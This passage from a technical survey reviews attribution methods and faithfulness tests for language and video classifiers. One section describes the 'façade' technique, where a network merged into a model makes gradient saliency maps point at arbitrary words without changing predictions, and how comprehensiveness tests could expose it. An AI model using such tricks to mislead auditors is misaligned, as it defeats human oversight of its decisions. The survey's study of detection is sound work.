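Walker and Ewetz defend both restrictions, arguing that without them the values along a path can explode or keep changing sign. They report that relaxing either one consistently made the results worse, but their table has an exception. When the scores came from integrated gradients multiplied by attention, Qwen 3 8B did slightly better without the division by row totals (0.346, against 0.351 with it; lower is better). For the plain perturbation method, the division clearly helped, lowering the result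 from 0.212 to 0.186.

Multiplying weights along a path also assumes that the answer uses whatever a prompt sentence contributed to a step. In the example, the colour gets a weight of 0.08 through the reasoning because the reasoning contains the word "blue", even though the answer uses only the number. Splitting the reasoning into smaller parts would reduce this error but make the matrix larger.

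A path in the graph is a testable hypothesis. In one example, a model had to list three of five facts, and CAGE traced the second and third items in the model's list partly to the first. Walker and Ewetz take this to mean that the model keeps track of the facts it has already used so that it doesn't repeat them. One could test this directly by deleting the first item from the reply and checking whether the model then repeats that fact.

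### Scoring whole sentences

CAGE's experiments treat each sentence of the prompt and reply as one unit. If sentences average 20 tokens, the 1,000-token prompt has 50 and the 500-token reply has 25, so the matrix shrinks from 624,750 scores to 1,550. Using the total log-probability of each reply sentence as the target would also cut the backward passes from 500 to 25. For gradient methods, Walker and Ewetz instead compute token scores and average them over each pair of sentences, which gives a readable graph but doesn't reduce the number of backward passes.

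Averaging token scores can rank sentences differently from summing them. Suppose one sentence has 30 tokens, one scoring 3 and the rest 0, and another has 3 tokens scoring 0.5 each. The short sentence ranks higher by average (0.5 against 0.1), but the long one ranks higher by sum (3 against 1.5). Neither method shows whether a sentence's score came from a single word, such as "not".

Working with sentences also makes attribution feasible for commercial models that return only text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei et al., 2026) trains a small surrogate network on prompts and replies from such a model to recognise which belong together. The training data also includes mismatched pieces of prompts and replies, and replies by people or other models. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that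 the surrogate scores as most compatible with a given sentence of the reply.

The mismatched pieces were essential to training the surrogate. A surrogate trained only to distinguish the target model's replies from those of people or other models learned the target's style, including openings like "Okay!". It picked a prompt sentence that supported a reply over one that merely shared its topic 57.2 percent of the time, close to chance. A surrogate also trained on the mismatched pieces was right 95.4 percent of the time.

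Training the system took 20,000 queries to the target model, and explaining a new prompt takes none. In these experiments, LIME needs about 1,000 queries for a prompt of average length, so explaining about 20 prompts with LIME takes as many queries as training the system.

The new system is less impressive on faithfulness. Rezaee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write short biographies from lists of facts. They then prompted it again, once with only the facts a method had selected for a sentence and once with only the others, and measured how much better the selected facts preserved the original sentence. When a separate model judged whether the new text still implied that sentence, the difference was 0.108 for the new system, 0.131 for LIME, 0.060 for simply matching words between the facts and the sentence, and −0.244 for a random selection. When the measure was the sentence's log-probability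 instead, word matching scored 0.725 and the new system 0.124.

One example shows how hard it is to say which map is right. A user asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and adds "Explain like I'm five". For one sentence of the reply, the new system gives the request for simplicity a score of 0.82. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the reply, gives that request 0 when asked to score the prompt. The topic came from the question and the childish tone from the request, so the ranking depends on whether the scores are meant to explain content or style. Neither system lets the user specify which.

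Rezaee and colleagues describe their results as observational, not causal. The surrogate learns which prompts and replies tend to occur together, without any information about what happened inside the language model when it generated a particular reply.

### Attribution from probabilities alone

Models that someone can run locally also supply the probability of every token, which allows attribution without gradients or a surrogate. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of the whole reply $r$ given the prompt $p$ with its probability when one token of the prompt is unknown:

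$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{p'} P(r \mid p')\, B(p')}$$

The sum runs over every version $p'$ of the prompt made by placing a vocabulary token at position $\mu$. The weight $B(p')$ is the probability of that token given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only from left to right, but Bayes' rule gives $B(p')$ from those predictions. The weight equals the probability of the token given the text before it, times the probability of the remaining text given everything up to and including the token, divided by the sum of these products over the vocabulary.

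This removes the need for a baseline to represent an absent word, because the comparison is with words to which the model assigns high probability in that position. A negative score means that the reply would have been more likely with other words there.

The formula also caps the scores. The sum in the denominator includes the original prompt, so it is at least $P(r \mid p)\,B(p)$, and $A_\mu$ can't exceed $-\log B(p)$. A token that the model could guess with 99 percent certainty from the rest of the prompt gets at most 0.01, however much the reply depends on it. This makes sense for measuring the information a token added, but it's misleading for finding which words the model used.

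Shilpika and colleagues used a negative score to predict correctly that changing a word in the prompt would improve a model's reply. They gave a small Llama model a text labelled "Passage" and asked when the Cassini spacecraft was launched, but the reply wandered off into a comment on grammar. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model preferred a piece that could complete "Sentence". When they changed the label to "Sentence", the reply began with a clear answer. This is only one example, but it tested the prediction by changing the input.

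The main drawback is that summing over the vocabulary takes about 2 million runs of the model for a 50,000-token vocabulary and a 40-token prompt. Shilpika and colleagues used a supercomputer's graphics processors to test seven short prompts on eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. They suggest summing over only the most likely tokens, which would greatly reduce the number of runs, but they haven't tried it. They report that their scores matched or beat five other methods in most tests, though seven prompts are too few to rank the methods.

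### Graphs over a model's internal features

A method that connects only written tokens can't show a step the model takes without writing it down. For example, a model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" straight away, and the text doesn't show whether it worked out that the state is Texas.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic use gradients to connect features inside the model. They train a replacement for the transformer's feed-forward layers, made of a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. For a given prompt, they add a correction so that the replacement's output matches the original model's. They then hold the attention weights and the denominators of the normalization layers fixed, much as Ali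 and colleagues do to repair gradient times input.

With these quantities fixed, each feature's input is a linear function of the features before it. The weight of an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $h_t$ is the input to $t$ before its activation function. The derivative covers only the direct route, without passing through other features. This is gradient times input again, applied between internal features, and because the function is linear it equals exactly what $s$ contributes to $t$. The graph runs from the prompt's tokens through the features to the logit of one output token, and Ameisen and colleagues prune the weak edges to make it readable.

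For the question about Dallas, a companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues found a path in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that runs through features for Texas to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a convincing map, because changing the supposed intermediate step changed the answer to match.

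The method requires full access to the model, and training the replacement layers takes a lot of compute. The corrections can account for part of the computation, and the graph leaves that part unexplained. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why a head attended to one token rather than another, which is sometimes the whole explanation. Each graph covers a single output token, and people have to work out what the features mean. Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

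## Testing whether word scores are faithful

Attribution methods often give different scores to the words in the same sentence, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone which scores are right. A person would call a review positive because of the word "superb", but the classifier may have relied on the exclamation mark. Most tests of word scores therefore edit the text and measure how much the model's output changes.

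### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and defined two measures that much later work has used. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the words that an attribution ranks highest, and $m(\cdot)$ the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. Then

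$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words. A high comprehensiveness is good. Sufficiency measures how much the probability falls when only those words remain, so a *low* value is good, which is easy to get backwards.

Suppose a classifier gives "a brilliant and moving film" a probability of 0.96 of being positive. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

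| Words ranked highest | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| "brilliant", "moving" | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| "a", "film" | 0.97 | 0.55 | −0.01 | 0.41 |

"Brilliant" is enough for the prediction on its own, so its sufficiency is nearly perfect. Its comprehensiveness is poor because "moving" can support the same prediction without it. Only the two adjectives together score well on both measures.

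Both results depend on how many words count as the highest-scoring. DeYoung and colleagues either took as many words as people had marked on average in that dataset, or averaged the measures over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. The table gives their averaged results for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, and shows how well each method's scores agreed with the human markings.

| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
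|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention gives the most plausible scores, but LIME does best on both measures of faithfulness. LIME has an advantage on these measures because it fits its scores to the model's output on altered texts, and the measures also alter the text. Occlusion did well on Atari screens for a similar reason, since the test covered pixels in the same way occlusion does. On a dataset of factual claims to check against sources, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037 and random scores had 0.034, so attention's ranking there was barely better than a random one by this measure.

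### Confidence on text the model never met

The fall from 0.96 to 0.55 in the invented example may partly reflect the unnatural phrase "a and film", as with a grey square on a photograph. A word can therefore look important merely because removing it breaks the grammar.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) systematically produced the opposite mistake in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the word with the lowest score and stopped just before the model's answer changed, which should leave the words that matter. In their best-known example, a model reads a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla and answers the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the question had been cut to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. By the formula above, "did" has a sufficiency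 of −0.13, which is better than the score of 0 it would get if the model's confidence had stayed the same.

This was typical. With a wider search for short versions, questions about passages shrank to 2.3 words on average, and so did questions about pictures. In a third task, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the second sentence shrank to 1.5 words. People couldn't do the same. Their score on the passage questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7 when they saw the shortened versions. When they had to choose between a shortened question and one with words removed at random, they were split almost evenly. (The passage or picture itself stayed complete, so the models could sometimes have guessed a likely answer from that alone.)

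Feng and colleagues blame the models more than the scores. In another example, the passage says where two football teams practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. "Broncos" had the lowest score and was removed first, and the model kept its answer even though the question no longer showed which team it meant. A map that gives "Broncos" a low score is faithful, because the model didn't need the word. But a map of the full question can't show what happens after several removals. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after a single unimportant word was removed.

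The models behaved this way because training had never rewarded them for being unsure about nonsense. Feng and colleagues trained them further on the shortened texts, teaching them to spread their probability evenly on such inputs. The passage questions then shrank less, to 5.0 words on average instead of 2.3, and accuracy on normal questions hardly changed. The gain was smaller on the other two tasks. These models predate BERT, but the lesson for sufficiency still applies, because a model can be confident when given only a few words even if those words are not a sensible reason for its prediction.

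### Planting a shortcut with a known answer

One way to avoid strange texts is to build a model for which the right attribution is known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022) by inserting artificial words into part of the training data so that these words determined the label. In the simplest case, one inserted word means "positive" and another means "negative". In harder cases, a word determines the label only if a second word is also present, or the label depends on the order of two words.

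A model could ignore the shortcut, so researchers need to test it on texts in which the inserted words contradict the rest. If the model follows the inserted words nearly every time, and a model trained on the original data doesn't, the shortcut drives the answer. A faithful method should then rank the inserted words first.

Bastings and colleagues compared gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME on BERT and on an older recurrent network. No method was best in every case. The ranking changed with the model, the dataset and the type of shortcut, and with details such as whether a word's score was the gradient's norm or its product with the embedding. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even with the simplest shortcut. The researchers therefore advise repeating the test for each new combination of task and model.

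This is the most convincing of the tests for someone who wants to find bugs, because a shortcut in real data is one. It is less informative about ordinary sentences, where a model may combine weak evidence from a dozen words. An inserted word could also score highly just because it is rare. Running the same method on a model that never learned the shortcut would reveal this.

### Controlling how much text remains

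Another approach damages the text less abruptly. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed "soft" versions of the two measures, which use each word's score $s_i$, between 0 and 1, as a probability. The sufficiency test keeps a word's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero, while the comprehensiveness test keeps it with probability $1 - s_i$. Each test then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change, relative to the change when every embedding is zero.

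Huang and Chan, who proposed Grad-ELLM, found that the sufficiency test rewards a method for giving high scores to every word. On IMDB reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores, 62 with Grad-ELLM and about 20 with the other gradient methods. Random scores therefore beat every gradient method except Grad-ELLM.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

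$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $n$ is the number of words. For example, suppose one method scores the words of a three-word text (0.81, 0.25, 0.04) and another scores them (0.9, 0.5, 0.2). Both methods rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 1.1 words on average and the second keeps 1.6. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ turns the first set of scores into the second, so the test now treats the two methods alike. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

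After the correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, as they should. Higher is better on both measures in these soft versions. Comprehensiveness is still troubling. On film review sentences with Mistral, random scores had the best comprehensiveness of all nine methods, 0.466. On Llama, their average of 0.779 beat attention, Value Zeroing and a method that replaces words with the help of a second language model.

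Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama comes from one dataset. It scored 2.398 on yes-or-no questions about passages, compared with less than 1 on each of the other four datasets. Without those questions, it drops from first to fourth. On Mistral it leads by 0.520 to 0.517, a difference too small to mean much.

Huang and Chan also report that the methods beat random scores only when the test involved more than half of the words. They don't know whether the models need that much context or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order. The correction equalizes the amount of text, but a sentence with some embeddings set to zero is still unlike anything in training.

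### ICE: random words and two kinds of editing

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, put the comparison with random words at the centre of the test. They keep the 20 percent of words with the highest scores, edit the rest, and measure how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for the full text, $s(x_r)$ its score for the edited text, and $s(\emptyset)$ its score for an empty one. The test then repeats this with 50 random sets of equally many words. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the attribution beats, so 50 percent is chance. This tests sufficiency and does not directly measure comprehensiveness.

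Deletion removes the words that the attribution did not pick, while infill replaces them with words from other texts in the dataset, leaving out words that suggest a particular label. In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50, and the attribution picks "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deletion leaves a score of 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. Infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61 and has a retention of 0.39. The win rates are 92 and 68 percent.

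Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, two Llama models, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, DeepSeek and LFM2. The English data were film review sentences, IMDB reviews, news topics and sentence pairs for which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. The table shows how much the type of editing can matter.

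| Model and data | Scores | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Deleting words makes attention look faithful for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, while infill makes it look worse than chance. This 44-point drop is the extreme case. In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and English dataset, the choice of editing method moved attention across the 55 percent threshold for positive evidence. On short texts, the median gap between the two methods was 1.7 points. Deletion usually gave higher win rates than infill on short texts and lower ones on long reviews, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves little of it intact.

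Under deletion, the English win rate was below 50 percent in 18 of 56 cases, 14 of which used gradient scores. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 "anti-faithful", which is too strong for the nine between 45 and 50 percent. The clear failures tend to come from gradient scores that rank opening words like "a" above the adjectives that express the opinion. On sentence pairs, the win rates had no detectable correlation with how well the scores matched words that people had marked.

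Win rates varied widely in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic too, from 12.0 percent (DeepSeek in German, with infill) to 82.7 percent (Qwen in German, with deletion). These figures need some caution because the main results give GPT-2's attention scores in French a win rate of 15.8 percent, while an appendix table gives 49.0 percent for apparently the same setting. Machine-translating the English sentences into French and German also changed the results, so differences between the datasets probably explain some of the variation between languages.

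The result also depended on the wording of the prompt. When GPT-2 classified sentence pairs, the win rate for gradients ranged from 14.7 to 68.6 percent across three prompts. But GPT-2 picked the right one of three answers only 31 to 34 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing, so there may have been little to explain.

DeYoung and colleagues had already reported random scores averaged over ten runs, so *ICE* isn't quite fair in presenting its random sets as something that earlier frameworks lacked. It does add a comparison for each text and a second kind of editing. Infilled text, such as "gorgeous a seductive an", isn't natural language either, and a third kind of editing can give a different result again. Replacing words with an "unknown" token cut attention's win rate for GPT-2 on film review sentences from 59.8 to 12.9 percent. Basu and Chakraborty dismiss that result because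 such tokens disrupt models that generate text. They sensibly advise using at least two kinds of editing and treating disagreement as uncertainty about the attribution. Agreement is good evidence, but two unnatural edits can also mislead in the same direction.

### Gradients that a model's maker has manipulated

None of these tests accounts for someone deliberately making the word scores misleading. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang, Tuyls and colleagues did this by merging a working model with a second network, which they called a façade. The façade hardly affects the predictions, but its gradients are much larger than the original model's, so whoever trains it can make the merged model's gradients highlight whichever words they choose, such as "the" and "of".

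This is possible because a function can have tiny values and still be very steep. The function $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ never gets larger than 0.001, but its gradient reaches 10. Adding it to a model's score would change almost no decisions, but its gradient could still dominate a gradient map.

The trick worked on models that classify text, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and answer questions. Saliency maps, Feng and colleagues' method of shortening texts, and searches for small edits that change a prediction all gave misleading results, because they use gradients to choose words. DeYoung and colleagues mention a similar result from Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to produce misleading attention weights.

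The randomization test probably wouldn't detect a façade. Randomizing the weights would destroy the façade along with the rest of the model, so the map would change and the method would pass. Comprehensiveness should detect it, because deleting "the" and "of" would barely change the prediction even though the map rates them highest. An auditor who receives a model from a company that may be hiding something should therefore also change the text and run the model, rather than rely on gradients alone. The result matters less for people who examine their own models. It shows that gradients can be unrelated to a model's decisions, but there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce a façade.

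### Training models on text with gaps

If the edited texts are unlike the model's training data, one can also fine-tune the model on damaged inputs before testing the attribution. According to Basu and Chakraborty, a method called F-Fidelity does this, but they object that it tests a different model from the one in use. The objection does not apply if the model in use was trained on such texts from the start.

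*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) splits faithfulness into two conditions. *Agreement* means that the scores predict, within some tolerance, how the output changes when the input is changed. *Validity* means that training has prepared the model for the changed input. Ordinary language models are not trained to handle inputs with a word deleted or its embedding set to zero, so tests that make these changes fail the validity condition regardless of the scores.

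Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions, often several at a time. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token, and the model learns to restore them. Occluding words with the mask token therefore produces inputs like those the model was trained on. Masked training had already made the mask token a meaningful baseline for single words in BERT. Because Steerling-8B trains on texts with anywhere from almost none to almost all of their tokens masked, it also suits tests that hide half of the words or all but a few.

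The argument for validity is good, with two reservations. Training masks words at random, so it rarely hides exactly the most informative ones, as a comprehensiveness test does. A mask also shows that some word belongs there, so masking a word isn't the same as deleting it. If someone masks "not" in "not good", the model may guess the missing word from the context.

Madsen and colleagues compute word scores using integrated gradients, with the mask token as the baseline. They say the path from the mask to the word runs through states on which the model was trained. Strictly, that is true only of the two ends, since training never used an embedding halfway between a mask and a word. Valid inputs don't guarantee faithful scores, either. The paper tracks four measures of interpretability as its models grow, but all four concern a separate part of the network that represents named concepts, such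 as "sports". These measures improved with scale, which is encouraging for the concepts but isn't evidence about the word scores. The obvious experiment is to mask the highest-scoring words in Steerling-8B and compare the effect with that of masking random words.

On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 percent. Madsen and colleagues describe their model as within about 10 percent of these competitors. That fits the competitors' mean of 57.8 percent, but the best of them, OLMo 2, scored almost 16 points higher than Steerling-8B.

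Heavy masking also directly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. As training moved from hiding about 20 percent of the tokens to hiding about 80 percent, scores began to fall once the share passed roughly half, and they ended about a quarter below their peak. In a short follow-up experiment, the model scored 28.0 percent on MMLU after more training with heavy masking, and 41.6 percent after training with masking rates spread evenly from low to high. Heavy masking was slightly better on school mathematics, at 35.5 percent against 32.8 percent. After a longer run with evenly spread masking and a better mix of data, the model reached 46.4 percent on MMLU.

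Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer and found that it reduced performance only slightly. They made no such comparison for masking. Their losses for diffusion models and ordinary next-token models can't be compared because they are estimated differently, so we still don't know how much capability a developer gives up for a valid masking test.

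## Computing a map over space and time for a video model

For a classifier that names the action in a video, the difficulty is the number of places to score and the way networks mix them. A clip of 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels has 802,816 positions, and most networks blend neighbouring moments long before they reach a decision. A space-time map gives a score to each region in each frame or group of frames. How finely it can divide time depends on the type of network:

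- A three-dimensional convolutional network slides its filters along the time axis as well as across the picture. Its feature maps are blocks with a time axis, which usually gets shorter from layer to layer.
- A two-stream network has one branch for ordinary frames and another for optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moved between two frames. Each branch has its own gradient and so its own map, and the second map marks movements instead of objects.
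- In a recurrent video network, a convolutional part processes each frame separately and passes a summary to a memory. Every frame keeps its own feature maps, but they influence the output only through the memory.
- A video transformer cuts the clip into small blocks, each one or two frames deep, and turns each block into a token.

All four keep a time axis somewhere, whereas the first layer of a game agent merges its stack of frames.

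### Grad-CAM with a time axis

Grad-CAM needs only one change for a three-dimensional convolutional network. Its sums run over time as well as over the two dimensions of the picture:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t,i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{tij}}, \qquad L^c_{tij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{tij}\Big)$$

Here $t$ is the position in time and $Z$ is the number of cells in the whole block. The map is coarse because the block has few cells. Suppose that by the last layer the network has shrunk time by a factor of 8 and each side of the picture by a factor of 32. The 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels become a grid of 2 by 7 by 7, so each cell covers 8 frames and a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. If someone claps in frames 3 to 5, the map can only place the clap in the first half of the clip. Classifiers often take their 16 frames at even intervals from a longer recording. If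 that recording lasts ten seconds, each cell covers five seconds.

The finished video doesn't show this, because software interpolates the two maps over 16 frames. The interpolation makes the highlight glide from one place to another, as if the network's reliance had shifted gradually.

The map can be even coarser in real networks. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022) applied Grad-CAM to networks that take 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels and got a grid of 1 by 4 by 4. The grid has only one time step, so it contains no information about time.

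An earlier layer has more cells, but its features are less related to the class. Its gradients also vary from cell to cell, so HiResCAM is safer there than Grad-CAM, as it is for agents that flatten their last layer.

*Saliency Tubes* (Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues, 2019), the first method made specifically for these networks, has the same limit. It multiplies each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the weight that connects it to the chosen class, drops the maps whose weight is below a threshold, adds up the rest and stretches the result to the size of the clip. In a classifier that averages each last-layer feature map, the gradient at every cell is that same weight divided by $Z$, so Saliency Tubes and Grad-CAM differ only in the threshold and the ReLU. Where a pattern that counts for the class overlaps one that counts against it, Grad-CAM subtracts the second pattern, but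 a positive threshold in Saliency Tubes removes it before the sum, so the cell stays bright.

Stergiou and colleagues showed examples from a network trained on sports and kitchen videos. In a tai chi clip, the highlights were strong during a backward step and a left-hand movement, but weak during the forward step between them. They didn't test whether the classifier needed the highlighted moments.

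### Passing evidence back through a recurrent network

Networks that process frames separately can give each frame its own map, but the evidence has to travel back through the memory, where gradients tend to fade. Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017), in *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, replace the gradient with a fixed amount of probability that flows back from the chosen class. Each unit $j$ divides its share among the units $i$ that feed it, and uses only connections with positive weights:

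$$P(a_i \mid a_j) = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i':\, w_{i'j} \ge 0} a_{i'} w_{i'j}} \quad \text{if } w_{ij} \ge 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

This is close to layer-wise relevance propagation without the negative weights. For a clip, the method has five steps:

1. Put a probability of 1 on the chosen action at the last time step and pass it back through the memory to the summary of every frame.
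2. Divide by the total over all frames, so that the shares for the whole clip add up to 1.
3. Repeat both steps with the signs of the final layer's weights reversed, and subtract the second set of shares from the first. This removes evidence that the action has in common with others.
4. Continue back through each frame's convolutional layers to get a picture.
5. Add up each frame's map to get its score in time.

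The third step subtracts one set of shares from another, and each set adds up to 1, so the differences always add up to 0. Even a clip of uninterrupted surfing therefore can't have a positive score in every frame. For example, if the shares of three frames are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for surfing and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with the weights reversed, the differences are (+0.3, 0, −0.3). Bargal and colleagues find where an action begins and ends by starting at the strongest frame and extending in both directions until a score turns negative, so their method will tend to cut short an action that fills the whole clip.

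They tested the timing by inserting one action into a clip of another to make a 128-frame video, without giving the method the inserted action's length. For actions of 65 frames, average precision was 62.0 percent, compared with 35.7 percent for marking the frames where the classifier gave the action a probability of at least one half. For actions of 11 frames, the figures were 4.1 and 3.4 percent, so having a score for every frame was not enough to locate a brief action. On real, uncut recordings, the map's strongest frame fell inside the action 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent for the frame with the highest classifier probability and 57.3 percent for a random frame.

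Computing one map takes only a single forward and backward pass. But the rule for dividing probability requires activations that are never negative, so Bargal and colleagues built their recurrent network with ReLU in place of the usual squashing function, and they report similar accuracy. Explaining an ordinary recurrent network already in use would require retraining it first.

### Masks that must change smoothly

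Both approaches need the inside of the network. A mask doesn't, or at least needs only a gradient with respect to its own values. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, look for the small part of a clip that is enough for the prediction. Their mask $M$ has a number between 0 and 1 for every position in every frame. Where it is 1 the network sees the clip $X$, and where it is 0 it sees a blurred copy:

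$$M^* = \arg\min_M\; \lambda\, \lVert \text{sort}(M) - r_v \rVert^2 - P_c\big(M \odot X + (1 - M) \odot \text{blur}(X)\big)$$

$P_c$ is the probability of the class. The first term sorts the mask's values and compares them with a list $r_v$ that has ones for the permitted share $v$ of the clip, say 10 percent, and zeros for the rest. This pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1 while fixing the mask's size. The optimization determines how the 10 percent is distributed across frames.

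Without a constraint on the mask's shape, the optimizer produced masks that jumped from place to place and gathered on the first and last frames. An optimizer that can choose any pixels can also find a scattered set that raises the action's probability without resembling the action, similar to the way tiny changes to a photograph can fool a classifier. STEP, the full method, therefore slides an ellipsoid 11 by 11 positions wide and 7 frames long through the mask, and rewards masks whose high values completely fill a few such ellipsoids.

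The main test was a pointing game, which measures how often the brightest point of a frame's map lands in or very near a box people had drawn around the person performing the action. The table gives the hit rate in percent on UCF101-24, a set of short clips of 24 actions, for the three-dimensional convolutional network R(2+1)D and a recurrent network.

| Method | R(2+1)D | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
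| Saliency Tubes | 41.4 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 47.5 | 35.5 |
| Excitation backpropagation | – | 46.5 |
| Mask without smoothing | 47.6 | 47.2 |
| Mask with ordinary Gaussian smoothing in time | 50.3 | 54.3 |
| STEP | 56.7 | 52.7 |

On the recurrent network, ordinary smoothing over time beat the ellipsoids, though the table gives the best of three widths for smoothing. The gain on R(2+1)D is real, but the pointing game measures how plausible a map looks rather than what the network used, and a network may recognise surfing by the waves. Bargal and colleagues saw this when they subtracted the evidence shared with other actions. The highlight moved from the surfer to the waves, and the hit rate fell from 61.5 to 39.1 percent.

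Li and colleagues also tested whether the maps showed when an action happened, using kitchen clips joined to neighbouring footage without the action. For R(2+1)D, they left out Grad-CAM and Saliency Tubes because those methods produce only two distinct maps for 16 frames. The frame STEP highlighted most strongly fell inside the action in 47 percent of clips, compared with 34 percent without smoothing and 46 percent with Gaussian smoothing, so smoothing helped but its form hardly mattered. On the recurrent network, excitation backpropagation did better than STEP, at 57 percent against 49.

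F-EP, from *Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models* (Lin, Bao and colleagues, 2021), optimizes a similar mask but removes flicker at an earlier stage, by filtering the gradient before each update. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the gradient as a sum of waves, from slow ones that vary gently across the clip to fast ones that change from pixel to pixel and frame to frame. F-EP keeps some of these waves, converts them back into a gradient and uses it to update the mask.

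In its best setting for R(2+1)D on UCF101-24, F-EP surprisingly keeps both the slowest and the fastest waves and removes those in between. It keeps waves in the slowest half along all three axes, which are $0.5^3$ or 12.5 percent of the total, and waves in the fastest fifth along *any* axis, which are $1 - 0.8^3$ or 48.8 percent. The best setting for the kitchen clips drops the fast waves entirely.

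Lin and colleagues showed the network only the highlighted parts and counted how often it still chose the right action. It was right 73.4 percent of the time with F-EP, 67.1 percent with STEP, 58.1 percent with Grad-CAM and 1.0 percent with SmoothGrad. Plain gradients and integrated gradients both stayed below 7 percent. But Grad-CAM beat F-EP on the kitchen clips, 48.0 to 44.4. A variant of Grad-CAM did best on TSM, a network that uses two-dimensional filters.

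They also wanted maps to follow the person or object from frame to frame, and measured how much of the annotated box the highlight covered. This makes a map easier to watch but can also make it wrong, because if a network recognises a dive from the moment of take-off, its map should be bright for that moment and dark afterwards. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Many of the kitchen clips don't show the target object in every frame, but F-EP highlights something in every frame.

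### What hiding part of a clip does to the motion

A score from a mask or from occlusion depends on what replaces the hidden part, and in video, unlike in photographs, the replacement can create or preserve movement. If a wall has a brightness of 0.6 in every frame, blacking it out in one frame makes the brightness drop by 0.6 and then rise by 0.6, so a filter that subtracts neighbouring frames responds to a flash that wasn't in the original video. Blacking out the same rectangle in every frame avoids the flash, but a runner who crosses the rectangle vanishes at one edge and reappears at the other.

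| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| One constant colour | Appearance and movement | New edges, and a flash if it covers only some frames |
| Blur | Fine detail | Most of the movement, since a blurred ball still crosses the picture |
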